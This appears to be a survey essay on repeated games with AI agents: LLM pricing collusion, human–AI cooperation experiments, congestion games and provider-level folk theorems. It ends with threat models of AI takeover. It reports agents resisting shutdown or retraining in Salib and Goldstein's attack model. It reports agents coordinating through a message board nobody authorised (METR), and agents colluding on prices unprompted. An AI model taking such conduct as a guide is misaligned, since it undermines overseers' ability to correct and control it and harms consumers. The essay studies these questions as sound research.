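Large language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents running on GPT-4, a model from 2023, set prices in a simulated market. The prompts asked for high long-run profits and didn't mention collusion. Pairs of agents soon charged more than competitive prices, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected how much more. The researchers traced the high prices partly to the agents' concern about starting a price war.

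Researchers disagree about what keeps the prices high. When Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. This punishment resembles the temporary ones that sustain cooperation in a folk theorem. *Self-play Q-learners can provably collude in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2025) gives some theoretical support by proving that, under fairly broad conditions, a Q-learner playing against itself learns to answer a defection with one round of defection and then return to cooperating.

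However, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) found that algorithms can reach prices close to the monopoly level even when they give no weight to future profits. The threat of later punishment can't deter such an algorithm from cutting its price. The high prices arose when algorithms learned only from the prices they had actually charged. When they also worked out what other prices would have earned, prices became competitive.

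The token game shows how this kind of learning can sustain cooperation by mistake. Suppose an algorithm last tried keeping its token when everyone else was keeping theirs, so it estimates that keeping is worth 1. Now everyone contributes and it gets 1.5, so it continues to contribute. If it tries keeping once, it gets 2, but if each trial moves the estimate only 15% of the way towards the latest payoff, the estimate rises to just 1.15. The algorithm would need five such trials before the estimate exceeded 1.5. An algorithm that calculated after every round what keeping would have earned would reach that point in five rounds.

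If punishment makes undercutting unprofitable, the high price can last even when sellers adopt better algorithms. If the algorithms have merely failed to notice a profitable price cut, the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, and a seller with a better algorithm could undercut the others and end the high price. Each explanation may be right for some algorithms. Forcing one seller to cut its price and observing how its rivals respond gives useful evidence, but researchers also need to check that the cut would have been profitable without that response.

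### How far to trust the measurements

Simple technical errors can distort experiments with LLM agents. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, reported results from 1,855 two-player games in March 2026 and later withdrew several after rechecking the transcripts. They had limited the length of each answer, and some reasoning models reached the limit before answering. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded these empty answers as defections. This happened in 78% of the rounds played by Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

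The error made cooperation appear to fall to 76% as the game went on. Among real answers, cooperation stayed between 89% and 95%. The error also distorted the scores of models that had answered properly, because they had played against opponents whose moves the software had made up.

The agents in their games also didn't know when play would end. Every match lasted 15 rounds, but the agents saw only the current round number. We don't know how long they expected the game to last, so we can't tell whether high cooperation in these games is generosity or equilibrium play. Tewolde and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by stating that there is an 80% chance of another round.

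Prompt wording can matter as much as the choice of model. In a bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun replaced a narrative description with a formal one that kept the same payoffs. GPT-4o-mini's rate of bluffing with low values rose from 8% to 67%, while Claude Haiku's stayed at 59%. Which model ranks as more honest therefore depends on the description used. The descriptions also differed in how clearly they showed the allowed moves, so removing the narrative may not have caused the change.

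Another concern with famous games is that the textbook answer may be in a model's training data. Tewolde and colleagues gave the actions neutral labels for this reason, but in one published transcript Gemini 3 Flash still identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs. Their agents did best in that game, which they think may reflect either its simplicity or its frequency in the training data. Researchers can address this by changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Huynh and colleagues did so in their games without risk, and most models still gave the familiar answer.

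Most of these experiments are also short. In the public goods game that Shi and colleagues used, GPT-5.2 broke almost all its announcements in the first round but only 1% in the ninth. Testing either round alone would have missed this change. Ten rounds were enough to reveal it, but not to show whether the later behaviour lasts. The pricing algorithms' behaviour took hundreds of thousands of rounds to stabilise.

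## What happens when people and AI systems play together?

People may treat an AI player differently from a human one even when the payoffs are the same. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) studied this in one-shot games without communication. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that people in that study expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a person, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Researchers call this drop in cooperation the machine penalty.

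One-shot games can't show whether the penalty lasts once players have seen how the others behave. Newer experiments with repeated games have had mixed results, which seem to depend a lot on what people can see and whether they can talk.

### One bot in a group of four

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested the penalty with a ten-round public goods game. Each group had three people recruited online and one scripted bot. In each round, every player had 100 tokens to keep or contribute. Each contributed token returned 0.375 tokens to every player.

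The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was a person and others that it was an AI. They also varied whether the bot gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's average contribution from the previous round. After each round, people saw only the group's total contribution and their own payoff.

The label made almost no difference to contributions among the 236 people in the analysis. Contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 in both conditions. People in the AI-labelled groups gave an estimated 0.4 fewer tokens per round, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more.

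Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, so Mutzner and colleagues also tested whether any difference was smaller than 5 tokens, and found that it was. This test wasn't in their preregistered plan. Their statistical model also doesn't account for people in the same group reacting to the same totals, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

The bot's strategy had no detectable effect either, even though a bot that gave everything added 100 tokens to the pot each round and a free-riding bot added none. People gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, but they couldn't tell which player had given the tokens. Forty-four people said they had doubted the label describing their group. When the researchers excluded them, the estimated effect of the label was about 3 tokens, still not statistically significant.

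These results apply to groups in which people are the majority and nobody can single out the AI. Mutzner and colleagues contrast them with a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues, in which people who believed that all their partners were machines cooperated less. Letting players punish one another raised cooperation, but only a combination of rewards and punishments removed the gap.

### Talking to the AI first

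In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, people knew who their partner was. The 234 participants, recruited at two British university laboratories, each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with an 80% chance of another round. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got 0.

Most participants played against GPT-5.2 and were told in the instructions that their partner was an AI chatbot. The rest played against one another. The researchers also varied when the partners could chat.

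| Partner | Chat | Participants | How often participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round of each game | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

One conversation before the game raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points (95% interval roughly 26 to 45), and further conversations added almost nothing. With chat before every round, people cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with another person. This difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Once the players could talk, there was no sign of a machine penalty, the tendency to cooperate less with machines than with people.

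Without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of its games with people, but people did so in only 58%. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. If people were trying to exploit GPT-5.2, this was usually a poor way to do it. GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat, and a player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 37 in the first round and 17 in every later round. At δ = 0.8 that averages 21, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout.

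Chat may have helped because GPT-5.2 told people what it would do and then mostly did it. An earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler found that, between people, talking before every round raised cooperation more than a single conversation did. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that talking before every round helps restore cooperation after a defection, and that people playing with GPT-5.2 rarely needed to do this.

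People also seem to have used different strategies with AI partners than with human ones. The researchers estimate that, under the same chat rules, 40% played tit-for-tat with another person and none did with the AI, while 15% cooperated unconditionally with a person and 40% did with the AI. But these strategies all lead to the same choices until somebody defects, and with AI partners and chat, fewer than one round in six came after a defection. The estimates are therefore weak evidence of how people would have responded to an AI that defected.

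Anwar and Georgalos also report that players kept their promises to cooperate in 94% to 98% of cases but carried out threats to punish in only half. The figure for threats mostly reflects GPT-5.2's behavior. It combines both partners' messages in games with chat before every round, where people made threats in under 2% of their messages and accounted for only about 14 of the more than 500 threats.

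Differences in location and chat length complicate the comparisons. The sessions without chat and those between people took place in Birmingham, while the two AI treatments with chat took place in Lancaster. Chats with the AI could last 120 seconds per round, compared with 40 for chats between people, partly to allow for delays in the AI's replies. The effect of chat is probably too large for a change of laboratory to explain, but such a change could explain the 8-point difference between partners. No treatment had people play one another without chat, so the experiment can't show whether there was a machine penalty before the players talked.

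### When someone else might ask an AI

Even when every player is a person, some may be taking advice from an AI. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) studied how this possibility affects people who aren't using AI. Groups of four played a public goods game once. Each player had 20 tokens, and each token contributed returned 0.4 to each player.

The main comparison involves 161 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool, none of whom was allowed to use AI. The researchers told 81 of them that nobody in their group was allowed to use it. They told the other 80 that some members of their group might be using AI to help make their decisions.

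The first group contributed an average of 9.53 tokens and the second 7.39, which is 22% less. The paper reports 29%, which is the difference as a share of the lower figure. The evidence for a decrease isn't strong. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a test for a decrease only, and the standard deviations imply a 95% interval for the difference of about zero to 4.4 tokens.

People in the second group also felt less close to the other members and thought others would consider a lower contribution appropriate. About the same share of each group said they would give more if others gave more, although those in the second group responded somewhat less strongly to others' contributions. This fits the idea that the possibility of AI advice changed what people expected of one another more than it changed their basic willingness to reciprocate.

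It isn't clear what people should have expected. When Atella-Suri and Kube put the contribution decision to two chatbots 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing in 95 cases. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing in 43 and everything in 54.

The same people then played a game in which everyone's return depended on the lowest effort in the group. The researchers had predicted that the possibility of AI advice would raise effort, because advisers might point out that everyone gains from high effort. Instead, average effort was 10.4 hours out of 20 when AI advice was possible, compared with 12.6 when it was not. A player who suspects that one other member will choose low effort has a reason to do the same, so uncertainty about the advice could be enough to lower effort.

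### Why the results differ

The results of the two public goods experiments differ by more than chance seems likely to explain. In Bonn, contributions dropped by about 11% of what people could give, while Mutzner and colleagues' interval excludes a drop of more than 4%. The return on a contributed token was almost the same in both experiments, so incentives probably don't explain the difference.

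One possible reason is that the Bonn participants played only once, so they had only their expectations to guide them. In a repeated game, a person who expects little from an AI can see after one round that the group's total is no lower than usual. This can't be the whole explanation, because the groups with the two labels already gave similar amounts at the start of Mutzner and colleagues' game. The descriptions of AI also differed. People who know that one player in their group of four is an AI can expect it to do only limited harm, whereas the Bonn participants didn't know how many members might use AI or what advice it would give.

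Another result makes uncertainty a less convincing explanation. Atella-Suri and Kube describe a 2025 study by Dvorak and colleagues in which an AI could make the partner's decision in several two-player games. People became less cooperative when they knew the AI was deciding, but not when they were unsure whether it was. In Bonn, the unconfirmed possibility of AI involvement was enough to reduce cooperation. The AI replaced the other person in the Dvorak study, while people still made the final decisions in Bonn, so participants in the two studies may have imagined different things.

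Chat could explain why Anwar and Georgalos found no penalty. As in the earlier experiments on groups of people, a conversation gives players a reason to expect cooperation before they have seen any. An experiment could test this by varying only the partner's label and the chance to talk, in one laboratory and with equal time for every chat. Showing some groups individual contributions and others only totals would test whether the label matters when people can see what the AI does.

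### Twenty commuters and two roads

Players can also do badly when none of them has a reason to free-ride. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied a game in which N commuters choose between two identical roads every day. If n of them choose a road, the trip on it takes

20 + 80n/N minutes.

If the commuters split evenly, everyone's trip takes 60 minutes. An even split is a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who switches alone slows the other road and so has a longer trip. It also gives the lowest possible average time. Coordinating is difficult because all the players face the same choice, but half must take each road.

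The researchers first ran the game with 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, with reasoning switched off. Each agent saw its own road and travel time for the last five days and, in most conditions, a daily traffic broadcast. The table shows the median result of ten 60-day runs with each broadcast.

| Broadcast | Average trip | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all switched roads every day |
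| Yesterday's time on each road | 71 minutes | Many switched each day, less uniformly |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 64 minutes | Stayed fairly close to an even split |
| The tip and a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% used the same road |

Without a broadcast, agents that had a slow trip tended to react the same way. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 on the faster one. All 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on one road the next day.

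The warning caused a different problem. Agents expected others to rush to the emptier road, so they stayed on the crowded one. Because nearly all of them did this, the rush never happened, and the next day's tip was to take the same empty road. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road took 95 minutes. An agent that switched alone would have needed 26 minutes, so the pattern is not a Nash equilibrium, yet all ten groups were still stuck in it after 100 days. Agents that chose a road by tossing a coin would have averaged about 61 minutes.

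Warning only some of the agents worked much better than warning all of them. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents saw the previous day's times, the average trip took 71 minutes when no agents were warned, 65 when five were and 95 when all were. The few agents that avoided the emptier road offset the others' tendency to rush to it.

How badly the agents did also depended on the model. The warning made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the emptier road more often too, but it added only about 3 minutes to Claude's trips and 5 to Gemini's, and neither model's groups got stuck. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning when it reasoned before answering. But reasoning didn't reliably prevent agents from getting stuck. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck with its default reasoning setting even when it received only the tip.

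People handled the same messages much better. In twelve rooms of 20 people playing for 40 days, the average trip took about 62 minutes with or without the warning, the same as if everyone had chosen a road by coin toss. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it. Ezaki and colleagues think this variety may have kept the roads balanced, but they didn't test that directly.

They then mixed people with agents in 24 new rooms of 20. Eight rooms had 5 AI players, eight had 10 and eight had 15, so 240 people took part. The AI players were GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, and everyone received the tip and the warning. People knew that some of the other players were AI but not how many, and the agents' prompt didn't mention people. People earned up to £2 extra for shorter trips. The table gives averages for days 6 to 40, with the earlier all-human and all-AI rooms for comparison.

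| AI seats out of 20 | Room average | People's average | Agents' average | How often people chose the emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 minutes | 61.8 minutes | – | 51% |
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 65% |
| 10 | 61.9 minutes | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 83% |
| 15 | 71.0 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 91% |
| 20 | About 96 minutes | – | About 96 minutes | – |

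The agents kept avoiding the emptier road, and the people took it. With 10 agents, there were enough people to fill that road, so the group did about as well as an all-human one. With 15, there were too few people to make up for the agents. If all 15 agents choose one road and all five people choose the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, for an average of 70. The actual results were close to this. An agent that switched alone would have cut its trip from 80 minutes to 44.

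The average trip time for the whole room doesn't show this inequality. It was almost the same with 10 AI seats as with none, although the agents' trips took 9 minutes longer than the people's. If each agent had been driving for a client, the clients would have had longer trips because their agents were similar, and the people who drove themselves would have benefited.

People appear to have learned to choose the emptier road from their travel times, without working out how many of the players were AI. In rooms with 15 agents, they chose the emptier road 62% of the time at the start and 95% at the end. They were much more likely to switch roads after a slow trip than after a fast one. When asked afterwards what share of the players had been AI, they gave average answers of 63%, 67% and 69% in rooms where the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%.

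The statistical evidence that traffic became less balanced with more agents depends on how independent the rooms were. The researchers grouped the rooms into eight blocks, each with one room of every type, and in all eight the room with 15 agents was less balanced than the room with 5. If the blocks are independent, the p-value is 0.0039. But some blocks drew on people recruited in the same sessions. Treating those blocks as single units leaves four units and a p-value of 0.0625, or two units and a p-value of 0.25 under a stricter grouping. These are the lowest p-values possible with so few units, so they reflect the small amount of independent data rather than inconsistent results.

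Ezaki and colleagues also point out that rooms that needed more people were filled first, so the number of agents was linked to when participants arrived. The researchers arranged the last six rooms after seeing earlier results. The all-human and all-AI groups played at other times and under different incentives. The prompts told every agent to think about how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged avoidance. The game had only two identical roads, with immediate feedback. The mixed rooms tested one model with one message, so they don't show what would happen if drivers used agents from several developers.

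Delegating to agents has worked better in a game where everyone should do the same thing. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) used a shared-target game like the one Huynh and colleagues later gave to groups of six AI agents. Groups succeeded more often when people chose agents to play the whole game for them than when people played it themselves. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. People also wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people would.

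In that game, an agent that can't change course halfway may help because its owner can't give in to temptation or react angrily to a disappointing round. On the two roads, agents that all stick to the same choice cause the congestion.

### Adding AI players to a population model

Because experiments last about an hour, researchers use models to study what might happen over longer periods. A simple model extends the earlier replicator calculation for the token game. Suppose every group has two people and one AI player, and δ is 0.8. As before, people play either grim trigger or permanent keeping, but the AI follows one fixed rule, whatever it earns. Both assumptions are simplifications, and the results below are calculations, not observations of people.

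| The AI's rule | Other person plays grim trigger: payoff from grim trigger / keeping | Other person always keeps: payoff from grim trigger / keeping | Share of grim-trigger people needed for it to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1.5 / 1.2 | 1.0 / 1.1 | 25% |
| Always contribute | 1.5 / 1.6 | 1.4 / 1.5 | It never spreads |
| Always keep | 1.0 / 1.1 | 0.9 / 1.0 | It never spreads |

An AI that also plays grim trigger lowers the tipping point from the earlier 50% to 25%, because each person needs to find only one other willing partner. An AI that always contributes removes the tipping point. Each person then gets more by keeping, whatever the other person does, because the AI goes on contributing. Once both people always keep, each gets 1.5, as much as under full cooperation, while the AI gets 0.5. As on the two roads, the people do well at the expense of whoever the AI represents.

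Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, compared rules for AI players in an evolutionary simulation where simulated players stood in for people. The AI players always cooperated, cooperated at a rate that the simulated players' strategies controlled, or copied what those players did. Cooperation evolved at a lower return on contributions only when the AI players copied the simulated players.

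In the one-shot token game, an AI that copies one of the two people at random can encourage contributions, because a person who contributes has a 50% chance of adding a second token to the pot. Each contribution then returns 1.5m on average instead of m, so a person breaks even once m reaches 2/3 instead of 1. At the usual m of 1/2, contributing still loses tokens on average. An AI that always contributes makes everyone richer but leaves the return on a person's own token at m.

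The experiments support some of these assumptions better than others. In the two-road experiment, the agents followed a nearly fixed rule and people moved towards whatever worked better, as assumed. In Mutzner and colleagues' groups, people gave about as much alongside a bot that always contributed as alongside one that never did, although the population model predicts they would learn to take advantage of the bot that always contributed. Ten rounds may be too few to learn this, and people who see only the group's total may never discover that one player will contribute whatever they do.

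## Where do the models fail to capture real interaction?

A standard repeated game has a fixed list of players who choose separately, face the same payoffs in every round and know what everyone wants. When some players are AI systems, any of these assumptions may be badly wrong. Theorists have more general models that relax most of them, but each model needs its own assumptions.

### Players who share an adviser

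People and software agents that consult the same language model may not choose independently, so Shaki and colleagues treat the companies that supply the advice as the players. Their clients play many copies of a small game at the same time. Clients are matched at random, and nobody can tell who advised the other side. Each company wants its own clients to do well on average.

If each provider advises only one side of a single-round game, for example only buyers or only sellers, clients behave as they would in an equilibrium of the ordinary game. Sharing an adviser leads to new outcomes only when clients of the same provider can meet one another.

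In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, two clients get −2 each if both cooperate and −4 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −5. One provider advises 90% of the clients and its rival 10%. In the only equilibrium of a single round, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect. Their average payoffs are:

- **Large provider's clients:** 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3
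- **Small provider's clients:** 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4

The large provider's clients mostly meet one another, so they would average −4 if it told them to defect. The small provider's clients rarely do, so they can exploit everyone else and lose little themselves.

The token game works similarly if a provider advises a share s of a large population and groups of three form at random. A client's group includes, on average, 2s other clients of the same provider. A client who contributes a token gives up 1, and the provider's clients together get back 1/2 + s on average, so the provider recommends contributing if s is above 1/2. With a share of 90%, its clients average 1.4, while a small rival's clients keep their tokens and average 1.9.

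A provider with a large share of the players gives its clients an advantage when players need to match. In one of the paper's coordination games, three players each pick 0 or 1, and those in the majority split a prize of 100. Each provider tosses a coin to choose a number and gives that number to all its clients. When the two providers choose different numbers, the large one's clients usually form the majority. If the providers' shares are 90% and 10%, the large one's clients win about 34.7 on average and the small one's about 21.3.

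Gaining a client can also make a provider's clients worse off on average. In a game for ten players, a prize of 100 goes to any group of exactly four who pick the same number from 1 to 100. A provider with four clients in the game earns an average of 12.25 per client. A provider with five averages just under 10, because the fifth can't join the winning four, and a provider with one earns nothing. Market share alone therefore doesn't determine how well a provider's clients do.

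If the game repeats, providers can threaten one another, but they may not know whom to punish. Shaki and colleagues illustrate this with three suspects in a heist (a planner, a burglar and a driver), who each accuse one of the others. If each suspect receives one accusation, all three go free and get 0. If two accuse the third, the third loses 2.1 and the other two gain 1 each. Three providers each advise 80% of the clients in one role and 10% in each of the other two.

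The providers can keep everyone at 0 by having planners accuse burglars, burglars accuse drivers, and drivers accuse planners. But if 1% too many burglars accuse planners, any of the three providers could be responsible, because each advises some burglars.

The solution is to review the providers in turn. The provider under review makes test moves at random times that the others can't predict. If another provider is cheating regularly, one of its deviations will eventually coincide with a test, and the total change in behaviour will be more than the provider under review could have caused alone. This clears the provider under review, and the review moves on to the next. If a provider under review deviates much more often than the tests require, the others punish it.

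With this scheme, Shaki and colleagues prove a folk theorem. Sufficiently patient providers can come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than its minmax payoff. The outcome is an ε-equilibrium, so a provider may still gain slightly by deviating.

The theorem assumes that clients follow their provider's advice. Shaki and colleagues defend this as an approximation and cite, among other evidence, a study in which participants agreed with ChatGPT's incorrect answer in 9 of 13 cases. In a dilemma, however, clients of a provider that advises cooperation can gain by ignoring it. In the token example, a client of the large provider who kept the token against its advice would get 1.9 instead of 1.4.

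That client could also switch to a small provider, but the model rules this out by fixing each provider's share. If enough clients switched that no provider advised more than half of the population, none would recommend contributing, and everyone would get 1. Agents can also act alike without any provider intending it, as the copies of one model did on the two roads.

### Players whose power changes

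A threat to stop cooperating works only while the other player still needs cooperation. Suppose that in each round of the token game there is a 40% chance that one player stops needing the others and keeps its token from then on. The other two can't gain by continuing to contribute, because two contributed tokens are worth exactly 1 to each of them. Everyone therefore gets 1 in every later round, however they behaved before.

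Future cooperation now counts only if the game continues and nobody has broken away. At δ = 0.8, with a 0.6 chance that nobody breaks away, the effective discount factor is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. This is below the threshold of 1/2, so grim trigger fails. It would work if the chance of a breakaway fell to 37.5% or less. If that chance is one half or more, grim trigger fails however patient the players are. If everyone knows in advance when the breakaway will happen, cooperation unravels backwards from that round, as it does from a known last round.

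*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models a more dangerous contest, in which either people or AI systems could end the game for good. It considers AI systems with roughly human-level abilities and goals that partly conflict with ours. Each side can ignore the other or attack by trying to disable it permanently. For people, attacking includes shutting an AI system down or retraining it.

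| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000. Salib and Goldstein think current law helps create the dilemma. An AI system is its owner's property, and the owner gains by replacing a system with the wrong goals. A system that expects to lose everything this way has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike first.

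Giving AI systems only a right to basic protection may not solve the problem. If people put an AI to work and it obeys, they have 5,000 to divide with it. The AI must get more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Both are possible with 5,000, but not with 3,999.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But courts could enforce small trades, such as computing time in exchange for work on a vaccine. In their model, each trade gives each side 3 units of value and leaves them free to trade again, while an attack gives the attacker 5,000 once, so trading brings more than attacking after 1,667 trades.

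This comparison leaves out discounting. With discounting, adding more trades is not always enough, though they expect it would be. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, and this exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.99, it is worth 300. The payoffs are only illustrative, and if each trade brought 300 instead of 3, a δ just above 0.94 would be enough. But the argument still needs trade to be both long-lasting and valuable relative to conquest.

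Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, so each side needs some confidence that the other won't attack. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in total, a player does better by trading only if it is at least 50% sure of this. If trade is worth 5,100, the player needs to be 91% sure. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people could still dominate AI systems, because giving up that advantage would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions.

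In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), Filan asked whether reputation could support small repeated trades without contracts. Salib replied that reputation alone tends to work in small, close communities, and that without legal rights an AI's owner could take everything it earned. He agreed with Filan's further objection that there is no dilemma if one side knows it would win a war. The model covers only AI systems that are strong enough to resist but can still be stopped.

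An AI system could move from one category to another during the game. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects to get 40% from war, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gives each more.

If the AI's chance of winning later rises to 90%, it would expect 72% from war, and people could keep at most 28% in a peaceful division. People who foresee this may prefer to fight now for an expected 40%. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this problem because it makes both sides richer. In this example, though, trade would have to increase the total by at least 43% to make up for the shift. If the AI left people only the 8% they would then expect from war, the total would have to grow to five times its size.

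They suggest slowing the shift with legal duties, such as a ban on AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. They also argue that people could still have something to sell long after AI systems surpass them at every task, because a very capable AI gives up more by spending time on minor work. That argument fails if people can't do any of the minor work, or if keeping them alive uses up something the AI needs more than their work, such as energy.

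Stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, are the standard way to model a game that changes. The analyst lists possible states, each with its own stage game, and the players' actions and chance together determine the next state. If a plan has the players choose actions a in state s, player i's average payoff from that state is

V_i(s) = (1 − δ)u_i(s, a) + δ × (average of V_i over the possible next states).

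The analyst then checks that no player gains in any state by choosing a different action once. The breakaway example has two states, before and after the breakaway. The table shows the averages at δ = 0.8, with grim trigger as the threat.

| Chance of a breakaway in each round | Contributing | Keeping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 40%, whatever the players do | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| 10% if everyone contributes, 40% otherwise | 1.36 | 1.20 |

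In the last row, the pot might pay for safeguards that make a breakaway less likely. Cooperation then helps preserve the conditions that make it worthwhile. An ordinary repeated game can't include this effect, because its stage game is fixed.

Modeling a stochastic game requires the probability of every change of state and the payoffs in every state. Nobody has measured these for people and advanced AI, and small errors can matter. In the token game, for example, grim trigger works if the chance of a breakaway is 37% but fails if it is 38%. Shaki and colleagues suggest extending their model of providers to stochastic games but have not yet done so.

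### Players and moves that change

Repeated games also assume that a player who cheats today will still be there to face the consequences tomorrow. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of replacing its agent each round. If the company is the player, its incentives don't change, because it still loses when cooperation ends. But if the agent has a goal of its own that its replacement won't share, the agent's effective discount factor is again 0.48, and it does better by keeping.

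The other players need to decide how well an old version's record predicts a new version's behavior. The differences between model versions described earlier suggest it may not predict it well.

Because AI systems can be copied, it is unclear how many players there are. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player. They argue this could be realistic, since millions of copies of one system might act together if they had the same goals and could coordinate. But they would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, because large numbers of coordinated copies could upset the balance that makes peaceful trade worthwhile.

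Treating humanity as one player is harder to defend. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that a company that shuts down an AI system gets the benefit, while any retaliation could fall on everyone. The company may therefore shut the system down when people as a whole would do better to leave it alone.

An agent that forgets earlier rounds can't punish anyone for what they did in them. If A's agent starts every round of the token game afresh and always contributes, B and C each do better by keeping their tokens, as people did in the population model with an AI that always contributed. A log of the previous round is enough to fix this, because contributing only if everyone contributed in that round works as well as grim trigger. But the players then have to trust whoever maintains the log.

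Analysts can model many of these cases by treating the company or user as the player and the choice of agent as its move, as in a meta-game. Copying, updating and resetting an agent are then moves too. This works as long as agents pursue their owners' goals. An agent with different goals has to be modeled as a separate player, one that its owner may be able to delete.

A model can also leave out moves that real players have. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes OpenAI agents that coordinated through a shared message board nobody had authorised. To show that a plan is an equilibrium, an analyst checks only the departures in the model, so one missing move can invalidate the result.

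In the token game, the move missing from the model might be to contribute a token and then secretly take it back. The log still shows three contributions, so players who rely on the log never react, and the thief gets 2 in every round. But the other two players get 1 instead of 1.5, so they could detect the theft from their own payoffs. Reacting to payoffs gives players some protection against moves that nobody foresaw. However, players who do this also punish accidents, which become more common as groups grow.

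When analysts learn about a move, they can add it to the game and look for equilibria again. But the model still omits moves that nobody has discovered yet, and capable agents may find some of those before analysts do.

### Objectives that are wrong, hidden or changing

The points in an agent's prompt may leave out something its user cares about. For example, contributing a token might also reveal private data, which lowers the payoff to C's user by 0.6 points. According to the prompt, C gets 1.5 points when everyone contributes, and grim trigger can sustain that outcome. But C's user actually gets 0.9, which is less than if nobody contributed.

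The agents have then reached a stable outcome that is cooperative when judged by their instructions but not by their users' interests. It may not last, because a user who notices the problem can change the instructions or withdraw the agent. An analyst could add the 0.6 to C's payoff function only after finding out about it.

Hidden objectives are easier to model. In games of incomplete information, which John Harsanyi developed in the 1960s, each player has a type that includes its payoff function. The other players don't know that type, but they know which types are possible and how likely each is.

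Suppose C values a contributed token at either 0.5 or 0.3, and only C knows which. An earlier section showed that C gains by claiming the lower value if the group then asks it for only half a token. The group can remove this temptation by letting C give half a token only if it accepts 80% of its benefit from the pot. The table shows C's payoffs when A and B contribute everything.

| C's true value | Gives a whole token, gets full benefit | Gives half a token, gets 80% of the benefit |
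|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

C no longer gains by lying, and at δ = 0.8 grim trigger can enforce either arrangement. But an honest C with the lower value gets 1.1 instead of the 1.25 it would get if the others could see its true value, and nobody receives the missing 0.15. The solution also works only if the group can withhold part of the benefit from C, which is impossible for many public goods.

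The group could design these options only because it knew the two possible values. If nobody, perhaps not even C's own agent, has considered C's real objective, no type in the model will represent it. Players may also disagree about how likely each type is, which can lead to the kind of failed threat that Clifton describes.

Objectives can also change during the game. If C's value falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and everyone sees the change, an analyst can model it as a new state in a stochastic game, and the players can agree in advance that C will contribute less after such a change. If only C knows, its smaller contribution looks like a defection, and the others may punish it.

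### What a simple model can justify

Salib and Goldstein defend their model as a simplification that isolates the most important features of a complex system. Because the model has only two players and two moves, a reader can see why both sides attack. A model that included every company, government and AI system might be more realistic, but it would be hard to tell which of its assumptions produced the result.

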